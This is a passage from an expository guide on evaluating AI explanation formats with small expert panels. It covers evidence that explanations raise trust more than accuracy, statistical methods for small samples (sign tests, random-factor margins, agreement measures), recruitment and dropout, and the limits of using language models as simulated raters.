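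In the chess study, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice session (*p* = 0.504) or with the assistant (*p* = 0.851). Shymanski and colleagues took this as support for the claim that placebic and informative explanations satisfy people equally, but a non-significant difference does not show equality. With about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

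People also did not rate placebic explanations higher than no explanation, although the researchers had set out to show that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the screen blurred briefly each time one appeared.

The pension study properly tested for equality with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size, here half a point on a seven-point scale. The data ruled out such a difference for satisfaction with the assistant (*p* = 0.048), but not for satisfaction with the practice session or for how much people thought the explanations had helped. Two of the three statements about the assistant were about enjoying it, which is different from being satisfied with an explanation.

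People with smaller errors gave higher ratings on the other two measures (the correlations between rating and error were −0.39 and −0.32), so those ratings contained some information about performance. However, the software had shown people their error and bonus after every test answer, so they already knew how well they had done when they gave their ratings, whereas an intensive-care doctor may wait hours to find out.

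### Later experiments

The broader evidence suggests that explanations often add little to the benefit of AI advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which explained advice improved people's performance, but not significantly more than the AI's output alone.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, so average accuracy did not improve. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) reports a similar problem when participants checked whether software had correctly aligned a patient's X-ray with a 3D scan. They rated the AI higher on trust and helpfulness when it came with explanations, but struggled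 to overrule it when it was wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures the researchers report.

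| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing people an argument for the AI's answer made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, although with 25 people in each group the differences are uncertain. Participants rated the AI's reasoning and the summary of it least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. Yet the full reasoning tied with the two-sided arguments for the most correct judgements, so here too the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped people judge answers correctly.

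### Why people like explanations that do not help them

This may be partly because fluent text makes people feel they understand. The analysis in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* suggests that LLM text raised trust by raising perceived understanding. People with less experience of such charts gained more. The reported gains are all in how people felt, so they don't show whether the text taught people something or only reassured them.

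People also overestimate how much they have understood. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded their answers and confidence at three points.

| Point in the task | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
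| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Only the AI's answer made people more accurate, and only the explanation made them more confident. A test can lower this confidence. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after answering questions about the model. If the shock panel's doctors rate their understanding, they should therefore do so both before and after a short test.

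An explanation can also teach people something without making them more satisfied. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, the general introduction did not raise satisfaction, but by the end, people who had read it were more likely than those given no explanation to say they understood why the system had changed a wrong diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains their results. People in the prediction experiment had to study the explanations, and they preferred the format that took less thought. People making decisions could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. They may have found the ingredient list too much work to check, or taken its complexity as a sign that the AI was competent. The researchers did not test this account directly.

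Experts can also like an unhelpful explanation because it matches what they already think. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them two patients whom a model had correctly flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, two explanation methods gave different lists of the three main factors behind the alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign.

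Twelve of the 14 participants said or implied that they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". The participants did not much mind that the methods disagreed as long as the alert was right, and six put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations.

These interviews are good evidence that clinicians favor plausible explanations, but weaker evidence that they disregard faithfulness, because the study treated an explanation as more correct when it matched the vital sign behind the alarm. The model might have relied on something else hours earlier, so the list that looked wrong could have been the faithful one. All the alerts were correct, so the interviews cannot show whether a plausible explanation would have led anyone to accept a false alarm. Four participants valued plausible explanations because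 these could challenge their view as well as confirm it.

### What can be said for ratings

Much of the evidence against usefulness ratings compares them with behaviour that is a poor measure of benefit. Following the AI's dose helps the patient only if the dose is right, and people can look at a chart without using it. Usefulness ratings may therefore be valid even if they don't correlate with either behaviour.

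Small samples also make real correlations easy to miss. If each doctor counts once, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant with the eye-tracking study's 19 doctors, and about 0.21 with the prescribing study's 86. The eye-tracking study could therefore have missed a fairly strong link between ratings and attention. The prescribing study gives better grounds for ruling out a strong link, but it could still have missed a weak one.

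Ratings may also help to predict whether people will use an explanation at all. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the attribution explanations in a working system. Nurses who viewed them more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). As the researchers acknowledge, satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and nobody checked whether they interpreted the explanations correctly. Ratings from a first session may not last. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a tool, and five of the specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed said trust depends on continued use.

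In some studies, satisfaction and understanding do rise together. The clearest case is *GANterfactual*, in which participants predicted whether a model would diagnose pneumonia from each of 12 chest X-rays. The model was right on six and wrong on six. Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted its output about 1.5 standard deviations better than those who saw either of two kinds of attribution map, and their ESS scores were about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

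The counterfactual group's lead in prediction may come partly from the task. Participants saw an explanation of each X-ray while predicting the model's diagnosis of it, and a counterfactual image is always designed to show the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs became clearer as they moved the slider, they could infer that the model had diagnosed pneumonia. But the counterfactual group also described the model's reasoning better in their own words afterwards, which is harder to explain by this clue. Participants learned the model's output after each prediction, so their satisfaction may partly reflect how well they had predicted it.

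Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement in a study of 80 people answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. People who read explanations written by a language model gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They also got the most answers right (72.5 per cent, against 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer) and corrected the most AI errors.

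In another of the team's experiments, which used visual puzzles, people given the same kind of explanation corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's errors. This was the lowest figure of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. A paragraph about a pattern of shapes is harder to check than a verbal argument, which a reader can check step by step. The format people like best seems to be the most useful for some tasks but not others, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

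### Measures to use alongside ratings

| Measure | What the doctor does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Says whether the model would sound the alarm for a new patient | The doctor may predict the patient's course instead |
| Detecting errors | Judges whether each output is right | A doctor who distrusts everything catches every error |
| Changing a decision | Decides before and after reading the explanation | Committing to an answer can change how the doctor reads |
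| Time | Works while the software keeps time | A fast doctor may have skipped the explanation |

In a prediction test, the developer should avoid the clue in the X-ray study by hiding the explanation for the patient being tested and checking what doctors have learned from explanations for earlier patients. In a pilot for *GANterfactual*, people often assumed that the model reasoned as they did, so participants in the main study gave their own diagnosis before predicting the model's. The developer could do the same, and should include patients on whom doctors and the model are likely to disagree.

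Error detection needs two figures. Cohen and colleagues use

agreement = right outputs that the person followed / all right outputs

error recovery = wrong outputs that the person replaced with the right answer / all wrong outputs

Replacing a wrong output with another wrong answer doesn't count as recovery. Some studies instead report a single figure, such as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. Like other pooled figures, it depends on how often the AI is wrong in the study. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50 per cent if half the answers are wrong, but 10 per cent if one in ten is.

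For doses and other quantities, the eye-tracking study used a formula for the influence of advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 200, the influence is 0.5, because the doctor moved half of the way to the recommendation. The influence is the same whether 300 was the right dose and the advice helped, or 300 was an overdose and the advice did harm. The formula is also undefined when the doctor's first choice equals the recommendation, because it then divides by zero.

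*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists several measures of this kind, including how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Like Brown's count of re-ranked inputs, these measures show influence, but they can show benefit only when the right answer is known. Some of the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed use a known right answer to count changes to right decisions separately from changes to wrong ones.

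Time is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the prescribing study, doctors took 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 with the AI's doses alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The small difference could mean the explanation was quick to read or that few doctors read it. Time is informative when the developer looks at it together with the decisions, because a format that saves ten seconds but leads to more mistakes is not an improvement.

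### A result from the shock panel

The developer already plans to record a treatment decision after each doctor reads the first format for a patient. To measure what the explanation changes, the developer can also record a decision before the doctor reads it. The doctor first decides using only the measurements and the bare output, then reads the first format and may change her decision. The three outside doctors have marked in advance which choices would be acceptable for each patient.

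The table gives invented results. Each format came first 12 times with a right output and 12 times with a wrong one.

| Format | Mean rating (−2 to +2) | Acceptable decisions, right outputs | Acceptable decisions, wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attribution | +0.9 | 9, then 11 | 6, then 4 |
| B, counterfactual | +0.3 | 9, then 10 | 6, then 8 |
| C, rule-based | +0.2 | 8, then 9 | 5, then 6 |

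The doctors like the attribution chart best, and it helps them most when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the chart is the only format that makes their decisions worse. In case 2, for example, the chart may have reassured doctors by listing lactate first, as they expected. The counterfactual gave a lactate level at which the alarm would not have sounded, which may have prompted them to ask whether the seizure had raised the patient's lactate.

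With so few decisions, these gaps could easily be chance. If they were real, the better format would depend on how often the model is wrong in the hospital. Compared with the counterfactual, the chart leads to one more acceptable decision per 12 right outputs and four fewer per 12 wrong ones. If a share *p* of the outputs is right, the chart comes out ahead when

*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.8

If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, doctors would make acceptable decisions for about 86 per cent of patients when shown the chart and 82 per cent when shown the counterfactual. In the study, where half the outputs were wrong, the figures were 63 and 75 per cent.

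This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Giving the man in case 2 fluid he doesn't need may do little harm, but leaving the treatment of the woman in case 6 unchanged could kill her. The developer should ask the outside doctors how much worse a missed shock is than a needless treatment, before anyone has seen which format the answer would favour.

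## What a small panel of experts can show

Suppose nine of the twelve doctors on the shock panel prefer the attribution chart and three prefer the counterfactual (an invented result). This would be only weak evidence that doctors prefer the chart, because twelve coin tosses give a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, about 15 per cent of the time.

### How many doctors have to agree

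That calculation is a sign test. It looks only at which of two formats each doctor prefers, and its *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided if doctors were equally likely to prefer either. When all *n* doctors agree,

*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*n*

The probability is multiplied by 2 because the doctors could also have been unanimous for the other format. If all five doctors agree, *p* = .0625, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so a panel of five can't produce a significant result whatever its members think. If all six doctors on a panel of six agree, *p* = .031.

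| Doctors with a preference | Smallest majority below the 5% threshold | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – |
| 6 | 6 against 0 | .031 |
| 9 | 8 against 1 | .039 |
| 12 | 10 against 2 | .039 |

If twelve doctors split 9 to 3 in their preferences, a two-sided sign test gives p = .146. The test excludes doctors who have no preference, so three undecided doctors reduce a panel of twelve to nine.

The test also misses many real preferences. If 75 per cent of all intensive-care doctors preferred the chart, at least ten members of a random panel of twelve would prefer it only 39 per cent of the time.

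### Why 72 choices are not 72 opinions

Each doctor compares the chart and the counterfactual for six patients, which makes 72 comparisons. Suppose the doctors choose the chart in 48 of them. If the 72 choices were independent, a result like this would very rarely occur by chance (*p* < .01).

But perhaps eight doctors chose the chart for every patient and the other four chose the counterfactual for every patient. The developer then has twelve opinions, each repeated six times, and a split of 8 against 4 gives *p* = .39. Or perhaps all twelve doctors chose the chart for the same four patients and the counterfactual for the other two. The doctors then agree strongly about these six patients, but the developer can infer little about another patient, because a split of 4 against 2 gives *p* = .69.

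*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes both the participants and the cases they judge as random factors, meaning samples from larger groups that the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Researchers often average each person's answers over all the cases and run an ordinary test on the averages. The result may then apply to other people, but only when they judge the same cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring either factor can seriously bias the analysis.

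### The margin around a difference

Judd and colleagues give formulas for many designs. The shock study matches the one in which every person judges every case in every condition. For the average difference between two formats, the squared standard error is

SE² = *s*(expert)² / *n*(e) + *s*(case)² / *n*(c) + *s*(residual)² / (*n*(e) × *n*(c))

Here *n*(e) is the number of doctors and *n*(c) the number of cases. The first standard deviation measures how much the gap between the two formats varies from doctor to doctor, and the second how much it varies from case to case. The third covers all other variation, such as one doctor's reaction to one chart. A doctor's overall tendency to rate generously doesn't affect the gap, because every doctor rates both formats.

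Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 on the scale from −2 to +2 (invented figures). With twelve doctors and six cases, SE² is 0.021 + 0.027 + 0.014 = 0.061, so the standard error is 0.25. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an approximate 95 per cent margin of ±0.49 points. Treating the 72 differences as independent would give a margin of ±0.27.

| Doctors | Cases | Approximate margin |
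|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 0.32 |

Doubling the cases helps slightly more than doubling the doctors, and twelve extra doctors are much harder to find than six extra patient records. If the number of cases is small and fixed, recruiting more people may never make the study sensitive enough, as the last row illustrates. Judd and colleagues expect this result to surprise researchers. In one research area they cite, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items to judge.

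Even these margins are too narrow. The factor 1.96 is correct only if the developer knows the standard deviations, but the developer has to estimate them from twelve doctors and six cases. The correction that Judd and colleagues use replaces 1.96 with about 2.3 here, which widens the first margin from 0.49 to 0.57. With that margin, the gaps in trust of about 0.2 points that Brown's team found would be too small to distinguish from chance.

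The developer can add cases without giving any doctor more work. If doctors 1 to 6 judge one set of six patients and doctors 7 to 12 judge another, the margin falls from 0.49 to 0.43. Each half of the panel still covers all six rows of the balanced schedule. But only six doctors then see each patient, which makes it harder to tell whether a case or a doctor is unusual.

*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* seems to give the opposite advice, that adding people increases power more than adding trials. This is right when the trials are interchangeable. If *s*(case) is zero, doubling the doctors halves all of SE², while doubling the cases halves only the residual part. But patients with septic shock and patients who have just had a seizure are not interchangeable, so the advice may not apply to a study that includes both.

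The research-methods blog Data Colada raises the more basic objection that the formulas treat the cases as a random sample, although researchers usually pick them by hand. It recommends focusing on whether the chosen cases have their effect for the reason the researchers propose, which changes how many cases a study needs and how to choose them. The objection applies to the shock study because the developer matched right and wrong outputs and made sure each wrong one contained a clue. The margin therefore applies to other patients chosen in the same way, not to new admissions in general. The developer should also report the gap between formats for each case, so that readers can see whether one patient produced it.

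### When the doctors disagree

An average can hide how far the doctors agree. For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the ranks add up to the same total for every format. With *m* people ranking *k* formats,

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*k*³ − *k*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between each format's rank total and the average total.

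The mean ranks from the 15 heart specialists in Haas's study imply rank totals of 19 for the attribution chart, 33 for the counterfactuals and 38 for the rule. The average total is 30, so the sum of squared deviations, *S*, is 121 + 9 + 64 = 194, and Kendall's *W* is 0.43. Twelve of the 15 specialists ranked the chart first, so *W* is moderate largely because they disagreed about second and third place.

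For ratings, an intraclass correlation similarly estimates the share of variation that comes from differences between the explanations. Suppose these differences contribute a variance of 0.2, differences in the doctors' general generosity contribute 0.3, and everything else contributes 0.5 (invented figures). The correlation is then 0.2/1.0 = 0.20 for one doctor's ratings and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/12) = 0.75 for the average of twelve doctors' ratings. A panel's average can therefore be fairly reliable even when any two members agree only slightly.

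A low value on either measure needs careful interpretation. If all the explanations are about equally good, the intraclass correlation will be near zero because there is little variation between them, even if every doctor gives every explanation about +1.

Agreement can also be low because the doctors have different jobs. Suppose six senior doctors all rank the formats A, B, C because they want to check an alarm quickly, and six trainees all rank them C, B, A because a rule is easy to learn from. *W* for the whole panel is 0, although each group agrees perfectly. If the developer treated this as measurement error and averaged the rankings, it would miss the difference between the groups, which is its most useful finding. Physicians and nurses in Brown's study also differed in how important they thought explanations were. A developer that expects such a split should name the groups before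 the study and recruit enough people for each. With six per group, only a unanimous preference is significant in a sign test.

### Ordered answers, many questions

An ordinal model does not have to treat the steps of a rating scale as equally spaced, as an average does. It estimates the odds that a rating falls above each step:

log odds of a rating above step *j* = format effect + doctor effect + case effect − threshold(*j*)

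The thresholds can be any distance apart. Suppose 40 per cent of the counterfactual's ratings are +1 or higher, and the model estimates that the chart doubles the odds of such a rating. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.33, so about 57 per cent of the chart's ratings would be +1 or higher. The simplest version of the model assumes that the chart doubles the odds at every threshold, which may be wrong if doctors tend to rate the chart either very high or very low.

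The model must also let the gap between formats differ from doctor to doctor and from case to case. Many researchers include only each person's and each case's general level. In simulations, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that this shortcut can greatly increase false positives. With only twelve doctors, however, the software may fail to fit a model this detailed. Judd and colleagues suggest dropping the most complicated interactions first, if there is good reason to think they are absent. The developer should also report the simple sign test, because anyone can check it by hand.

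Testing each questionnaire item separately raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing three formats in pairs on the eight ESS items takes 24 tests. If no format were better than another and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. The real chance is lower, since answers to the items tend to be correlated. The standard precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/24 = .002. A majority of 11 to 1 has a p-value of .006, so only a unanimous preference among the twelve doctors would pass. It makes more sense to choose one main comparison before the study, such as the overall ratings of the chart and the counterfactual, and use the items to describe what the doctors liked.

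An interval is more informative than a verdict of "no difference". If the chart scores 0.2 points higher with a margin of 0.57, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.77, so the doctors could mildly prefer the counterfactual or strongly prefer the chart. An equivalence test, like the one in Shymanski's pension study, would require the whole interval to fall within a range chosen in advance, for example 0.3 points either way. Under the invented figures, even 24 doctors and 12 cases would not be enough, because the margin would still be 0.32.

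### Thirteen votes on dairy software

For *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, Girmay and Möhrle (2025) surveyed people who develop software for dairy farms. An imaginary herd-management system assessed each cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection, and explained the assessment in four formats: a short text, a set of rules about healthy ranges, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of the cow's measurements over time.

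The software providers guessed how well farmers would understand each format and how far farmers would trust a system that used it, rating both from 1 to 5. They also voted for the format they thought would suit farmers best. The researchers had already asked farmers about the same formats. Thirteen of the 25 providers who took part and 14 of the 23 farmers completed the survey.

| Format | Providers' votes | Median understanding: providers' guess, farmers | Median trust: providers' guess, farmers |
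|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| Rules | 6 | 4.0, 5.0 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| Herd comparison | 1 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 3.5 |
| Time series | 3 | 3.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 2.5 |

The providers' medians differ little between formats. Seven of the eight medians are 4. With 13 whole-number answers, the median is the seventh in order, so a change in one person's answer could move it by a full point.

The survey gives little reason to think that providers in general favour rules, even though the votes look more decisive. Six of the 13 providers chose rules, which is slightly less than half, although the paper at one point calls them a majority. If all 13 had voted at random, some format would have received six or more votes about 32 per cent of the time. Eight votes would have been needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

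Girmay and Möhrle say that their sample is too small to be representative, and they conclude only that providers' assumptions about farmers are not always accurate. Their best evidence is the time series, which providers expected farmers to trust but find the hardest format to understand. Farmers found it easy to understand, trusted it least and still chose it as their favourite. The researchers could not explain this preference. The medians are unreliable with so few people in each group, but a developer who relied on the providers would have had no reason to suspect that farmers might prefer the format they trusted least.

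The written comments suggest one reason why the providers were poor stand-ins for farmers. Two of those who favoured rules said rules were easy to implement, which helps a programmer but doesn't matter to a farmer.

### Who takes part and who drops out

Girmay and Möhrle asked associations, partners and three software companies to forward their survey to suitable people. This is a practical way to reach busy specialists, but nobody knows how many people received the invitation or why most ignored it. People who answer a colleague's request may also be unusually interested in the subject or keen to help.

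Colleagues tend to think alike, too. Suppose the shock developer recruits all twelve doctors from one department, and their preferences have a correlation of 0.2 because they trained together and use the same charts (an invented figure). As evidence about doctors in other hospitals, the twelve are worth

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 3.75

unrelated doctors. Two doctors from each of six hospitals would be a better panel.

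Dropout can change a result as much as recruitment. The 12 providers who did not finish the dairy survey could have chosen any format, so the share of all 25 who favoured rules could be anywhere from 24 to 72 per cent. Four extra votes would have put the time series ahead. Some of the 12 may only have glanced at the first page, but others may have given up because the formats confused them, and the opinions of that second group would have been especially useful. A similar share of those who started Brown's study did not finish it.

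Mixed-effects models can use the answers of people who finish only part of a study. Judd and colleagues warn that the estimates are unbiased only if the missing answers are missing at random, an assumption they call highly dubious. It fails, for example, when a doctor leaves after the third counterfactual because he hates them. The developer should save every rating immediately, ask anyone who leaves why, and report how many people it invited, how many started and how many finished.

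Doctors who helped build the shock model should not be among the twelve. They know what each chart is supposed to show and can fill in whatever it leaves out, and they have a stake in the result. They can still check that the cases are medically sensible. If the developer can't find twelve others, it should report these doctors' ratings separately.

### What a few experts are good at finding

Most of these problems concern estimates of how many doctors prefer something, or by how much. A small panel is much better at finding faults. If each doctor has a probability *q* of noticing a particular fault, and they notice it independently, then

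probability that at least one of *n* doctors notices = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each doctor independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault, a panel of five has an 83 per cent chance of catching it and a panel of twelve has a 99 per cent chance. If each doctor has only a 5 per cent chance, even a panel of twelve has just a 46 per cent chance, so small panels will often miss faults that few doctors would recognise.

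One expert's report can be enough to reveal a flaw in an explanation, because the developer can check it. When a cardiologist in Haas's study objected that a sodium level in a counterfactual was incompatible with life, it did not matter whether the other 14 had noticed. The same goes for a doctor who points out that a rule uses a blood test the night shift can't order.

Seeing no errors in a small panel is weaker evidence than seeing one. If none of the twelve doctors misreads the chart, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of doctors who would misread it is still 22 per cent.

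Small panels can also reveal needs that the developer had not thought of. One dairy software provider pointed out that some cows always have slightly raised values, so a rule with a fixed healthy range would keep flagging them, and only the trend is informative. The same problem arises with the shock patient whose blood pressure is always low. Another provider said that the herd comparison was clearest for large herds, while a colleague found it confusing for large herds. Two comments can't settle who is right, but they give the developer a reason to test the format on a large herd. Several farmers and at least one provider asked to be able to switch between formats, which the vote for a single best format had not offered as an option.

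### Language models as extra raters

Language models are one possible substitute for scarce experts. Across the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted for AI models, the models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results. For the study of healthcare professionals, the average was 0.57, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.64.

In that study, 12 of the 14 models ranked three dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the professionals' ranking. Three of the six possible orders correlate positively with any given ranking, so a model choosing at random would have a 50% chance of a positive correlation. Twelve out of 14 is better than chance, but several of the models came from the same company, so their rankings are not independent, and neither are the panel's 72 choices. Good results on one task also did not carry over to another. Claude 4.8 Opus and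 Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the human order exactly in two studies of laypeople, but their dashboard rankings correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking.

Kenny and colleagues use a pair of badly calibrated thermometers to explain when a model's ranking should be right. The thermometers can still show which of two places is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. A model can likewise rate every format too high and still rank them correctly, as long as it overrates them by similar amounts. This works best when people respond very differently to the formats. If doctors prefer the chart to the counterfactual by only 0.2 points, a small bias in the model's ratings could reverse the order.

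Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) compared ratings by GPT-5.4 with those of 48 online participants, who were not domain experts. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.69. This may be partly because both people and the model rated explanations higher for clarity than for other qualities. For simplicity, the model ranked the four explanations in the same order as people did (a correlation of 1.00). For how well an explanation supports a decision, it ranked them in nearly the reverse order (−0.89). Four explanations are too few to trust either figure, as the researchers acknowledge, but a hospital would care most about decision support.

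The role assigned in the prompt (end user, manager, data scientist or developer) accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the model's simplicity ratings. Someone developing an AI tool for shock who asked a model to "be an intensive-care doctor" would be measuring how the model portrays such a doctor.

Simulated raters also agree with one another too much. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), 38 people rated two kinds of explanation, and no explanation, on five statements adapted from Hoffman's measures. GPT-4o did the same task 38 times. The *F* statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the spread among raters, was 22.86 for people's ratings of understandability and 5,385 for GPT-4o's, because its 38 runs gave nearly the same ratings. People's ratings of the two explanations did not differ significantly on any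 of the five statements, while GPT-4o's differed on all five.

The same problem appears when models stand in for experts. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, gave a survey to six cybersecurity professionals and had six models answer as people with matching backgrounds. The models' answers were consistent but differed systematically from the experts', varying less and falling closer to the middle of the scale. Six experts are a small sample for this comparison, but *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same narrow spread and avoidance of extreme answers on a questionnaire about distrust of the health-care system.

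Giving a model more information about a person can add little to the accuracy of its simulation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated "twins" of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20. Twins built from 14 demographic facts were almost exactly as accurate as those built from all the answers.

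One of their figures can be read in favour of simulation. The twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as that of ten randomly chosen people would be, which is not far from what a panel of twelve offers. But the people studied were members of the general public, and nobody has shown that the figure holds for intensive-care doctors judging explanations. Adding more twins also would not remove their shared bias, whereas a human panel becomes more accurate as it grows.

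Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but capability alone does not seem to be enough. In Kenny's comparison, GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, while the larger and more recent GPT-5.5 reached 0.71.

Kenny, Giarimpampa, Hu Fleischhauer and their colleagues all recommend using models to supplement people. The shock developer could use one to find ambiguous questionnaire items, or to cut seven candidate formats to three before taking up any doctor's time. It should not use one to replace a doctor who drops out. Adding 100 simulated doctors to the twelve would nearly eliminate the doctor term in the standard error and shrink the margin from 0.49 to about 0.34, even though no more doctors had seen the charts.
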